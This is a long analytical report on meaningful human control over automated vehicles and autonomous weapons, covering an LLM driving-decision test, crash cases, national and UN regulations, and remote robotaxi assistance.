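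Safety had a strong effect in the right direction. A longer time to collision multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 20, and a waiting vehicle multiplied them by nearly 4. The time spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference (p = 0.70), although it represented both the driver's impatience and the cyclist's discomfort. This average may combine opposite effects, since a longer wait changed how the model responded to the oncoming car.

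Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry made it *less* likely to overtake the cyclist. The decision varied with the passenger's reason, but in the wrong direction, because being late gives little reason to stay behind a cyclist. Perhaps the information about the hurry acted as a warning against rashness. A test of tracking has to specify which way a decision should move, since a test that checked only for covariation would count this result as a success.

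The length of the explanation had the largest effect. Asking for only a few sentences divided the odds of overtaking by about 66. No one's reasons for or against passing the cyclist depend on how much the car writes, so this sensitivity to length is the same kind of fault that Nozick's conditionals expose in the wolf classifier.

Long explanations can also take too long to generate while driving. Unrestricted answers took about 17 to 20 seconds on average, by which time an oncoming car initially 8.5 seconds away would have passed. Short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds. When the researchers connected the model to a driving simulator, they used the short answers, and the car passed the cyclist on an empty road but stayed behind when another car was coming.

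### The choice of a right answer

*CARE-Drive* treats overtaking as the correct decision because, according to the paper, a clear majority of experts recommended it. The interviews show such a majority only among the specialists who volunteered an opinion, and only for a scene with an empty opposite lane. The researchers still used overtaking as the standard when they chose how GPT-4.1 should reason, including in a scene with an oncoming car.

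In that scene, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93% of runs when it compared the options at length, compared with 77% on an empty road. The researchers interpreted the 93% as strong agreement with the experts. The gap of 8.5 seconds may well have been safe, since drivers in a study they cite passed cyclists with about 3.3 seconds to spare on average. But an oncoming car is not a reason to overtake more often. A vehicle waiting behind also had inconsistent effects, reducing overtaking from 77% to 40% on the empty road but increasing it in the larger set of tests with oncoming traffic.

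These results come from three models that were no longer the newest when the paper appeared. The researchers left out GPT-5.2 because of access and cost, and a newer model might be less sensitive to the length of its answer. The method is easier to apply to other models than the numbers are, since anyone can run the same prompts on them.

A newer model would face the same limit on what the test covers, however. The researchers supplied the time to collision, the waiting vehicle and the passenger's hurry as text. The dashboard image stayed the same throughout the 3,600 decisions, so the model never had to see that the oncoming car was closer or infer that the passenger was late. A car can therefore pass *CARE-Drive* and still hit a cyclist whom its cameras miss. Uber's test car failed at this earlier stage of perception, because its software kept reclassifying the woman with the bicycle.

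### From reasons to responsibility

Suryana's dissertation presents this work as an attempt to fill three gaps, which he calls ethics, engineering and evaluation. The specialist interviews identify the relevant reasons. The supervisor and the trajectory scores build those reasons into a car's decisions, and the Tesla interviews and the steering experiment examine whether people's control can be assessed in practice. He describes Calvert and Mecacci's earlier equations as hypothetical and dependent on strong assumptions about how reasons lead to decisions. *CARE-Drive*, a separate study, extends the same approach to systems whose internal steps are hidden.

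The sequence makes sense, but it doesn't consistently preserve the priority on safety. The specialists treated safety as non-negotiable, whereas the trajectory score lets a driver's impatience outweigh it. The policy in *CARE-Drive* states the priority again but doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Linking the formulas better to the interviews would probably improve the simulated car more than making the formulas more elaborate.

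Suryana concludes from the steering experiment that behaviour can reveal aspects of tracking, but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". Nor can it be inferred from the computer models. Suppose two carmakers sell cars with identical software, including the constant that equates a metre over the line with a second of waiting. At one company, an engineer chose the constant, knows how it affects cyclists and accepts that people may blame her for it. At the other, somebody copied it from a published paper and nobody has thought about it since. Both cars would score the same in every simulation, but only the first company would have somebody who met the tracing condition.

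## Who is assigned control in law when the car drives itself

Police, courts and insurers need to know whom to pursue after a crash, so legislators can't leave the tracing question as open as philosophers can. We can ask whether each law names somebody who understands the driving system, and whether that person knows they are answerable for it. Most of these laws name a company, which only partly answers both questions.

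### A treaty that no longer needs a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which appeared to forbid driverless taxis, so its member countries added Article 34bis. The article has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021). Under the text published by the United Nations, a vehicle meets the requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose rules the system meets.

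Article 34bis treats the requirement for a driver as met even if the seat is empty. It doesn't make anyone the driver, so each country has to decide who takes over the driver's duties. A UK government memorandum (2021) welcomed this freedom to allow automated driving while regulating its safety. But the old rule guaranteed that there was a person to question after a crash, even if it was sometimes the wrong person, and the treaty no longer guarantees this for automated vehicles.

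### Ten seconds for the driver on call

Level 3 cars still have a driver who can take over. The main international rule for them is *UN Regulation No. 157*, on automated lane keeping, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). It first allowed automated driving on motorways at up to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*.

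When the driver must take over again, the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car must stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to do so, unless there is a severe failure. Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover in a simulator. But a car covers about 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher limit it has to detect a problem from more than twice as far away.

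UNECE also requires the car to switch off films and other distractions on its own displays as soon as it issues a takeover demand. The rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, which also slows takeovers. For heavy vehicles, an amendment requires the system to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, according to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*. These checks can establish that the driver is present and able to respond, but not that the driver knows how the vehicle is likely to fail.

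*Autonomes Fahren* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), from the parliament's research service, sets out the duties that German law adds for the level 3 driver. The driver may look away from the traffic but must take over at once if the car signals them to, or if they notice, or ought to notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. After a crash, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless they can show that they took proper care. The car must record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over, which should help distinguish a late response from a malfunction.

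It is hard to reconcile allowing drivers to look away from the road with requiring them to notice when they need to take over. A driver reading a report might reasonably miss the start of heavy rain, and a court would have to decide whether they should have noticed. Drivers know they may be held responsible for taking over late, but they may not know which changes on the road affect the system.

Drivers of Level 2 cars remain in charge throughout. A separate UN rule, reproduced on EUR-Lex, prohibits driver assistance from adversely affecting the driver's control over the vehicle. "Control" here means the ability to operate the car, which a driver can have without meeting either of the Delft conditions, tracking and tracing.

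### Britain's responsible company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides up the driver's old duties. The "user-in-charge" is a person who is in an authorised car and in a position to control it, but is letting it drive itself. This person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, with exceptions such as using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state (Slaughter and May, *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*).

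Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Vehicles that do not need anyone aboard who could take over must also have a licensed operator to oversee them. A register will show which company is responsible for each vehicle, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

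Suppose an authorised car drifts out of its lane on a motorway and injures a motorcyclist. If the car were level 2, police would probably start with the person behind the wheel. Under the Act, they could look up the responsible company instead, which greatly reduces the risk that the person in the driver's seat becomes a moral crumple zone. CMS notes that the government may also issue a notice over lesser harms, if a company breaks a requirement and road users suffer "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

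The Act also creates offences to stop companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving, according to Carrilho. These offences may do more for tracing than the user's immunity does, because a driver who believes the advertising will misjudge what the car can do. The Act's main provisions are not yet working, and the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027, so courts have yet to decide what a responsible company ought to have known about its cars.

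### Germany's technical supervisor

German law comes closer to the tracing condition. Since 2021, it has allowed driverless level 4 vehicles to operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to deactivate it and approve manoeuvres.

The Deutscher Bundestag briefing lists what the vehicle must be able to do. Together, these requirements show how a supervisor might help a car stuck behind double-parked vans at a solid line:

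1. The car finds that it cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops in as safe a place as possible and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It suggests possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line.
4. The car checks the manoeuvre and refuses to carry it out if it would endanger anybody.

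This is much like the traffic management centre that Delft researchers imagined. A particular person, rather than the car, must decide when the car may depart from the law. The statute also ranks some of the reasons a car must respond to. If harm is unavoidable, protecting human life has the highest priority, and the car may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. These rules partly satisfy the tracking condition, but only for emergencies.

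In Germany, supervisors are liable only if they negligently or deliberately breach their duties, and the law does not presume that they were at fault. Victims can be compensated without proving such a breach, because the vehicle's registered keeper is liable for damage regardless of fault. A fault in the automation generally does not excuse the keeper, and victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. These rules largely close the gap in compensation without having to identify a person who understood the car. A gap in culpability can remain, because the keeper may have to pay for a crash that nobody could have foreseen.

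The supervisor plausibly meets the second half of the tracing condition, because the law makes them personally answerable for their own mistakes. It is less certain that they understand the car well enough. A separate regulation, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, covers the requirements for supervisors and their duties, but even a well-trained supervisor may not know why the car misjudges a particular kind of junction. They can answer for approving a manoeuvre, but hardly for a design fault that makes the car hit somebody without asking for help.

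### Newer rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted Regulation 185, which covers vehicles that need no driver, on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first global regulation of fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation will not apply in countries that object to it or choose not to apply it (United Nations, 2026).

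In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety body proposed amending the existing text so that a car would begin to hand over control only if it can detect that the user is available, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They thought the existing text could be misread as requiring the car to start handing over whenever the user asks. That reading would give priority to the most proximal reason, the user's wish to drive, even if the user was half asleep.

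The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. As of May 2026, they allowed only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The rules also cover dual-mode vehicles, but these may switch between the driver and full automation only when stationary. This means the car never has to wake someone to take over at motorway speed, but it also makes a dual-mode car much less convenient, since a commuter would have to stop before taking the wheel.

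In the United States, the states make many of these decisions. In 2017, Texas passed Senate Bill 2205, which made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law while the system is on. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, the state introduced rules that require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Requiring a plan should at least make someone at the company think about emergency vehicles in advance, which is part of the purpose of tracing.

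### A company where tracing asks for a person

The table applies the two tracing questions to these rules.

| Rule | Who answers while the car drives itself | Does that party understand the system? | Does a person know they answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Each country decides | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| UN Regulation 157 (level 3) | The driver, for taking over | Availability matters, not knowledge | Probably, for a late takeover |
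| British Act | The responsible company | Some of its staff presumably do | The company does; an engineer may not |
| German level 4 law | The keeper for damage, the supervisor for their own mistakes | The supervisor does in part | Yes, for their own mistakes |
| UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer, for proving safety | The safety case should record what staff know | The company does; an engineer may not |
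| Texas rules | The system's owner or the licensed company | Some of its staff presumably do | The company does; an engineer may not |

There are good reasons for naming a company rather than an individual engineer. A company can pay large damages, still exists after an engineer has resigned, and can recall every car with the same fault. Prosecuting an engineer for a department's decision might only create another scapegoat.

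A company can know something in the legal sense without any one person knowing it. At Uber, nobody had the job of connecting what different staff knew about the test cars, and making the company legally responsible for the cars would not have given anyone that job. A large fine might have persuaded the company to assign it, but that depends on how managers respond to the law.

The mismatch therefore arises partly because liability law and the tracing condition have different purposes. Liability law mainly has to decide who pays, and the threat of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. Tracing requires a person who can foresee the harm and feels bound to prevent it. Regulators could satisfy both by requiring each safety case to name someone who understands it, has accepted responsibility for it and has the authority to delay a release. The company would still pay, so the named person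 would not bear the whole burden.

### What remote staff can do

Driverless taxis get help from people working remotely. The most detailed account of their work is *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an inquiry by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey into seven American companies that operate self-driving vehicles. Markey uses the report to argue for stricter rules, but its evidence comes largely from the companies' own answers.

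Remote staff assist cars that cannot proceed or cannot determine how to. They usually give guidance, approve an action or clarify what is in the road, while the software continues to steer, brake and accelerate. Tesla's staff, however, can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US-based response team can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

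Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one agent for about 43 cars. None of the seven companies would say how often staff intervene, but Waymo's figures set a rough limit. If each agent helps one car at a time and the whole fleet is in service, 70 agents can provide at most 4,200 minutes of help in an hour, or 1.4 minutes per car. No remote agent is helping the car for nearly all of each trip, so these agents cannot be supervising the cars as a level 2 driver is supposed to.

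All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. However, the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This one case shows that the software's check can fail, but not how often. An agent may also answer less carefully if they believe the car will reject a bad answer, while the car may proceed because an agent has approved. German law relies on a similar check by the car, so it could have the same problem.

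Markey's office also criticises the delay in communication. Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car at 30 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in that extra tenth of a second. This could matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, and the report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It matters less to someone answering a question about a stationary obstacle, who will probably need several seconds to understand the scene. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay makes remote *assistance* dangerous.

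The criticism about driving licences is more relevant to tracing. About half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas, and they must have a local driving licence but do not need an American one. A licence is a crude test of competence, but an agent needs to know American traffic rules, including when a car must stop for a school bus. Markey's office does not know whether the agent in the school-bus case had an American licence, so the case does not show that the policy caused the error.

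If the connection to their helpers fails, several companies' cars are designed to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over. Markey's office takes this as a sign that the cars depend on those helpers. It is also a sensible backup, and German law requires one. But stopping can do harm, as the Texas emergency crews found.

### Whether remote staff could meet the tracing condition

A remote agent could meet the tracing condition for a single piece of advice. A well-trained agent could understand how the car will use an answer and accept blame for a careless one. It is much less plausible that the agent could meet the condition for the whole journey. If the car hits a cyclist without asking for help, possibly no remote agent knew there was a problem.

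Agents also lack the authority that a fuller version of tracing would require. The managers who decide how many agents to employ, when the car should ask for help and whether to suspend service have much more control over the risk. They can also see how often interventions happen, which outsiders can't. Tracing for a robotaxi should therefore lead mainly to them and to the senior engineers. Blaming the agent alone would be even less justified than blaming the Uber operator alone, because an agent serving dozens of cars cannot watch any one of them continuously.

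US federal rules do not yet settle any of this. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA began updating its guidance on automated driving in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*. But the guidance is voluntary, and the consultation is due to run until July 2027.

### What policymakers have taken from the Delft account

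Delft researchers have had direct access to policymakers. Santoni de Sio was a member and the rapporteur of a European Commission expert group on driverless mobility, as he explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021). The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), covers road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. It makes 20 recommendations, according to AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020). But the group was independent, and its recommendations are not binding.

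Santoni de Sio and colleagues also mention that people could use the project's findings in the UN's work on vehicle regulations and in the Dutch law on experiments with self-driving vehicles. Public authorities, carmakers, insurers and licensing bodies took part in the project's discussions, which is good evidence that the ideas reached people who write rules, but not that the rules changed as a result. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically address how institutions should adopt their framework, and they leave this to future research.

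No binding rule on automated driving appears to adopt tracking and tracing as legal conditions. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as still mainly an academic idea whose unclear meaning makes it hard to apply directly in policy or legislation. Even the Delft version, which states these two conditions, would need more work before a court could use it. A statute would have to specify how much a responsible person must understand, how an inspector could check this, and what happens to the company's approval when that person leaves.

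## Comparing weapons and cars

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the tracking and tracing conditions for weapons. They argue briefly for applying them more widely, because human control and accountability matter wherever life and physical integrity are at stake, and transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. This is a good reason to want human control over cars, but it doesn't show that the same two conditions would provide it. Cars differ from weapons in who uses them, how, and whom they endanger.

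### The 2018 verdict on weapons

The three main objections to autonomous weapons are that machines cannot draw the distinctions the laws of war require, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and that nobody may be responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely agree with the first. They think existing systems are likely to fail the tracking condition, because these systems cannot follow a commander's reasoning about whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, or adjust to morally important facts, such as whether a civilian has apparently joined the armed resistance. A weapon that could start an attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment would therefore not be under meaningful human control.

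Under this verdict, future weapons could still meet both conditions if engineers and institutions improve and commanders use the weapons only in suitable operations. The verdict also does not settle when a person has to make the decision to attack.

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* that nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to a machine unless people determine that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven read him as requiring an operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. They reject this requirement because they hold that people can control an outcome from a distance and through technology.

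Mark Roorda, who studied military targeting, locates control much earlier. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) describes six phases, from analysing the commander's goals to assessing the results. The central decision is the one after which people can no longer influence the violence. A sniper makes it by pulling the trigger. If the weapon is a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks, people make the decision when they launch it, even though it may fire much later. Whoever makes this decision must consider the situation, how it might change, how the weapon will behave, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and their orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be acceptable, they should postpone or cancel the attack.

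Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control through planning, but deny that following today's procedures is enough to satisfy the tracing condition. A commander might have to judge whether the software can obey the law in a particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off in time. Having an official duty to make these judgements doesn't mean a commander is able to make them. Commanders who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results.

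This criticism is stronger against Roorda's optimism than against his rule, since he already requires commanders to be reasonably familiar with how a weapon will respond. He even notes the paradox that commanders may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because they understand it less well. The reply to Asaro is also incomplete. It shows that a commander can be responsible for an attack without approving each shot, but the duty Asaro describes concerns whether a machine may start a killing at all, and someone could be fully responsible for breaching that duty.

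### Stricter and wider models of control

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) defines control by what it has to achieve. People must be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, it must be possible to hold somebody criminally responsible, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives. The paper distinguishes five ways of dividing the work between a person and a program.

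| Division of work | Place in the proposal |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Allowed by default |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Allowed by default |
| A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Only in exceptions that states agree on, such as targets chosen during planning |
| A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Only in agreed exceptions, for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
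| A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Ruled out, unless time and space are so limited that the choice is really a person's |

The exceptions would depend on what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, the Israeli Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, long enough for somebody to move the radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore criticise the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. Their model is stricter than the Delft account about when people must be involved, and much easier to turn into a rule.

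States have not agreed on such a rule. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Merel Ekelhof (2018), who interviewed and observed military practitioners, doubts that the operator is the right person to examine. *Autonomous weapons* describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other staff have already approved the target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the bombs. The pilot flies to the area, and a computer suggests when to release a satellite-guided bomb. The pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the target, and never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

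A person made the final movement in this attack, but other people made most of the judgements that mattered. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the military organisation and we should ask how the organisation secures it. This is close to the wide Delft sense of "system". An important difference is that the Delft tracing condition is meant to exclude cases where control is distributed so thinly that nobody understands the whole attack.

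### Which differences weaken the conditions

The table sets out four differences between weapons and cars, and what each does to the conditions.

| Weapons | Cars | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained commanders in a chain of command | Members of the public who bought a product | Little affected | Weakened for drivers |
| A discrete decision to attack | Control throughout a journey | Harder to meet, easier to test | Weakened |
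| Intended harm | Accidental harm | Weakened as a guide to who is responsible | Not weakened |
| Enemies and civilians | Fellow road users who never agreed to the risk | Weakened in its original wording | Not weakened, but silent on consent |

An army can train its commanders, test them, forbid them to use a weapon and punish them for misusing it. A carmaker has little of this power over its customers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that even trained commanders could understand autonomous weapons well enough, so they have more reason to doubt that ordinary drivers can understand automated cars. Drivers are also slow to take over and poor at watching for rare failures. The tracing condition can still be met if responsibility is traced to the manufacturer instead, whose managers and engineers have training, ranks and assigned duties. This works better for a robotaxi than for a level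 2 car, whose maker still relies on the driver to supervise it.

Tracking depends less on the user's training. A driver's wishes may be vaguer than a commander's orders, but traffic law expresses many of the public's reasons. Engineers can build those reasons into the car without the driver's help.

**Attacks and journeys.** Roorda's central decision has no obvious equivalent on the road. Switching on level 2 automation is not a point of no return, because the driver can still brake, and a driver who does it every morning hardly deliberates. The passenger in a robotaxi decides even less. The closest equivalents are a company's decisions to release a new version of its software or to open service in another city. These are deliberate and leave records, but the company makes them long before most of the situations the cars will encounter, which makes it harder to trace a particular crash to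 someone who could have foreseen it.

The contrast is one of degree, because the Harpy NG also spends hours responding to events nobody predicted. But a car has to respond to reasons continuously, including a cyclist's wish for more room and a passenger's wish to stop, so tracking is more demanding for cars. It is also easier to check in cars, because engineers can observe them in ordinary traffic every day, whereas battles are rarer and the enemy tries to deceive the machine. The 2018 condition requires responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify, so in this respect it suits cars better than weapons.

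When a weapon kills somebody, it may be doing what a commander wanted, and we can then identify the reason it tracked and whose reason it was. When a car kills a cyclist, usually nobody wanted this and everybody had a reason to prevent it. Veluwenkamp's argument that shared reasons cannot show who is responsible is therefore a stronger objection in the case of cars.

Tracing works well for accidents, as the example of the drunk driver shows, but the stakes of a responsibility gap are different for cars than for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that a state's payments to victims cannot replace the punishment of war criminals, because punishment also declares that the act was wrong. That argument has less force for most road crashes, which are not crimes. An insurer's compensation can meet much of the victim's claim, though it does not establish whether anyone could have prevented the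 crash.

Cars differ from weapons in what the people in charge owe to those they endanger. A commander may lawfully act against an enemy soldier's strongest reason, which is to stay alive, but nobody on the road is a legitimate target, so a car must take everyone's safety into account. Lack of consent does not by itself distinguish the two cases, because neither road users nor civilians in a war zone agreed to the danger.

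This exposes a limit in the original account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise tracking as responsiveness to the reasons of the people who design and deploy a system, but pedestrians do neither. Delft researchers later added pedestrians and cyclists to the account in their own right, a change it needed to work for traffic.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires the consent of the people put at risk. Ordinary drivers also endanger each other without asking, but each usually bears the risk as well as imposing it. A robotaxi company imposes risks on pedestrians while its managers may be in another city. Even if the company understood its cars thoroughly, accepted responsibility for them and programmed them to give pedestrians plenty of room, residents might still reasonably complain that nobody had asked them. Their complaint is about democratic authority,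 and a vote or a public hearing would answer it better than another test of the car.

### If driverless cars crash less than people

The objection that requiring human control could do harm is more serious for cars than for weapons. Suppose that driverless taxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers, who get tired, drunk and distracted. A rule that kept these safer cars off the road until they met the tracking and tracing conditions would lead to more deaths, whereas a commander who refuses to use an autonomous weapon may save lives.

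The premise is an assumption here, since neither the Delft papers nor the work on weapons measures the crash rates of driverless taxis. A fair comparison would need human drivers on the same kinds of road, crashes counted in the same way for both, and a lot of driving. If people in some city caused one death per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone, and about a 5% chance of driving 300 million. Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury figures become informative after fewer miles.

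Even convincing figures would apply only to the software and roads they came from. A good record on city streets, for example, would provide little evidence of how cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

Better evidence could remove these doubts, but the Delft reply is meant to hold even then. Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat safety and human responsibility as the two main values at stake. They want automated driving to reduce the number of crashes without creating serious new threats, and they want people to remain answerable for the threats that are left. If nobody is answerable, victims may have a legitimate grievance and the public may come to distrust the technology. The 2018 paper also distinguishes control from performance.

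This view is partly right. If a software update made every car in a fleet slightly worse at detecting wheelchairs, a wheelchair user hit by one of those cars would be entitled to ask who approved the update and what they knew, even if the fleet were still safer on average than human drivers.

Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose that driverless cars reduce a city's injuries from 100 to 60 a year, but injuries to cyclists rise from 10 to 20. The tracking condition lets us object that the cars have become worse at responding to cyclists' reasons, which a single crash rate would not show.

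The reply has two weaknesses, however. First, Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not keep the values separate, because they also argue that safety depends on human control and clear responsibility. If that were true, a long record of safe driving would suggest either that the cars were already under enough control or that they didn't need it. Second, the claim is unproven, and they themselves list the connection between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety as a subject for future research.

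The second weakness is that they do not say how to weigh safety against accountability when the two conflict. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and driverless cars would kill 40, but nobody could properly answer for ten of those 40 deaths. Keeping the cars out would avoid those ten deaths but lead to 60 more deaths overall. It is hard to believe that accountability matters that much, and most of the people at risk would surely prefer the safer streets.

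Amoroso and Tamburrini reply differently to the claim that machines do better on average. A machine can outperform people overall and still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person who is substantively involved might catch such errors, so a person and a machine together could be safer than either alone.

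This reply works for a weapon if a trained operator has time to look at the target. It works badly for a car, because a driver who has stopped paying attention will catch few errors in the second or two available and may cause others by grabbing the wheel. The people who can usefully correct an automated car are mostly the engineers who study its mistakes afterwards.

The best response to the objection is to make accountability a condition of operating safer cars. A regulator could admit the cars but require the company's safety case to name a responsible person with the power to suspend the service. This would have far fewer drawbacks than a ban, and it would rarely force a choice between saving lives and holding someone accountable. If it did delay a much safer car for years, the regulator should relax the requirement. The Delft account gives a reason to value both safety and accountability,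 but it doesn't justify blocking safer cars solely because no one is accountable for them.

### Whether "control" still means what campaigners wanted

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could accept all this and still object that the Delft account uses their term in a different sense. They worried that people were becoming more distant from the use of force. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) objects to attacks in which planners leave sensors and algorithms to determine when and where force will be applied. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier must understand the intentions behind a person's actions, which a robot could not do. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell proposed a treaty against removing people too far from any decision to kill.

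On the Delft account, distance alone does not matter. The people in control may be programmers or legislators who acted years earlier and never knew where the weapon would be used. A government could therefore claim that a weapon was under meaningful human control because lawyers had reviewed it, an engineer understood it and a general had accepted responsibility. The Dutch government's view of control at the planning stage shows that states find such arguments attractive. A rule that a person must choose each target is much easier to state in a treaty than a requirement that a system respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Vague conditions tend to favour whoever interprets them, which in war will usually be the army that owns the weapon.

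In the Delft account's defence, campaigners have always wanted more than closeness to the attack. Ekelhof quotes Article 36 as saying that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The F-16 pilot is close to the attack but contributes little of the judgement behind it. If campaigners want that judgement to be informed and responsible, they need to examine the people who chose the target and designed the weapon. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, people in the weapons debate now seek to apply the concept to design and development as well as to the operator's authorisation. The Delft account would also keep most existing weapons out of any complicated battlefield unless they were supervised.

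The defence shows that closeness is not enough, but campaigners can reply that it may still be necessary. Someone who thinks a person must decide whether this particular human being dies will not be satisfied by a well-informed engineer. The tracking and tracing conditions do not include that demand, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven should say openly that they have set it aside rather than present the conditions as a full account of what the campaigners meant. They could add a third condition for lethal force without contradiction, since the first two are only necessary.

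This loss matters much less for cars. Nobody decides that a particular cyclist should die, so there is no such decision to reserve for a person. The person closest to the crash is also often the least able to prevent it. The wide sense of control therefore seems to fit cars better than weapons, for which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven devised it.

Even so, a passenger who hears that a robotaxi is "under human control" will probably imagine somebody watching the road and ready to stop the car.
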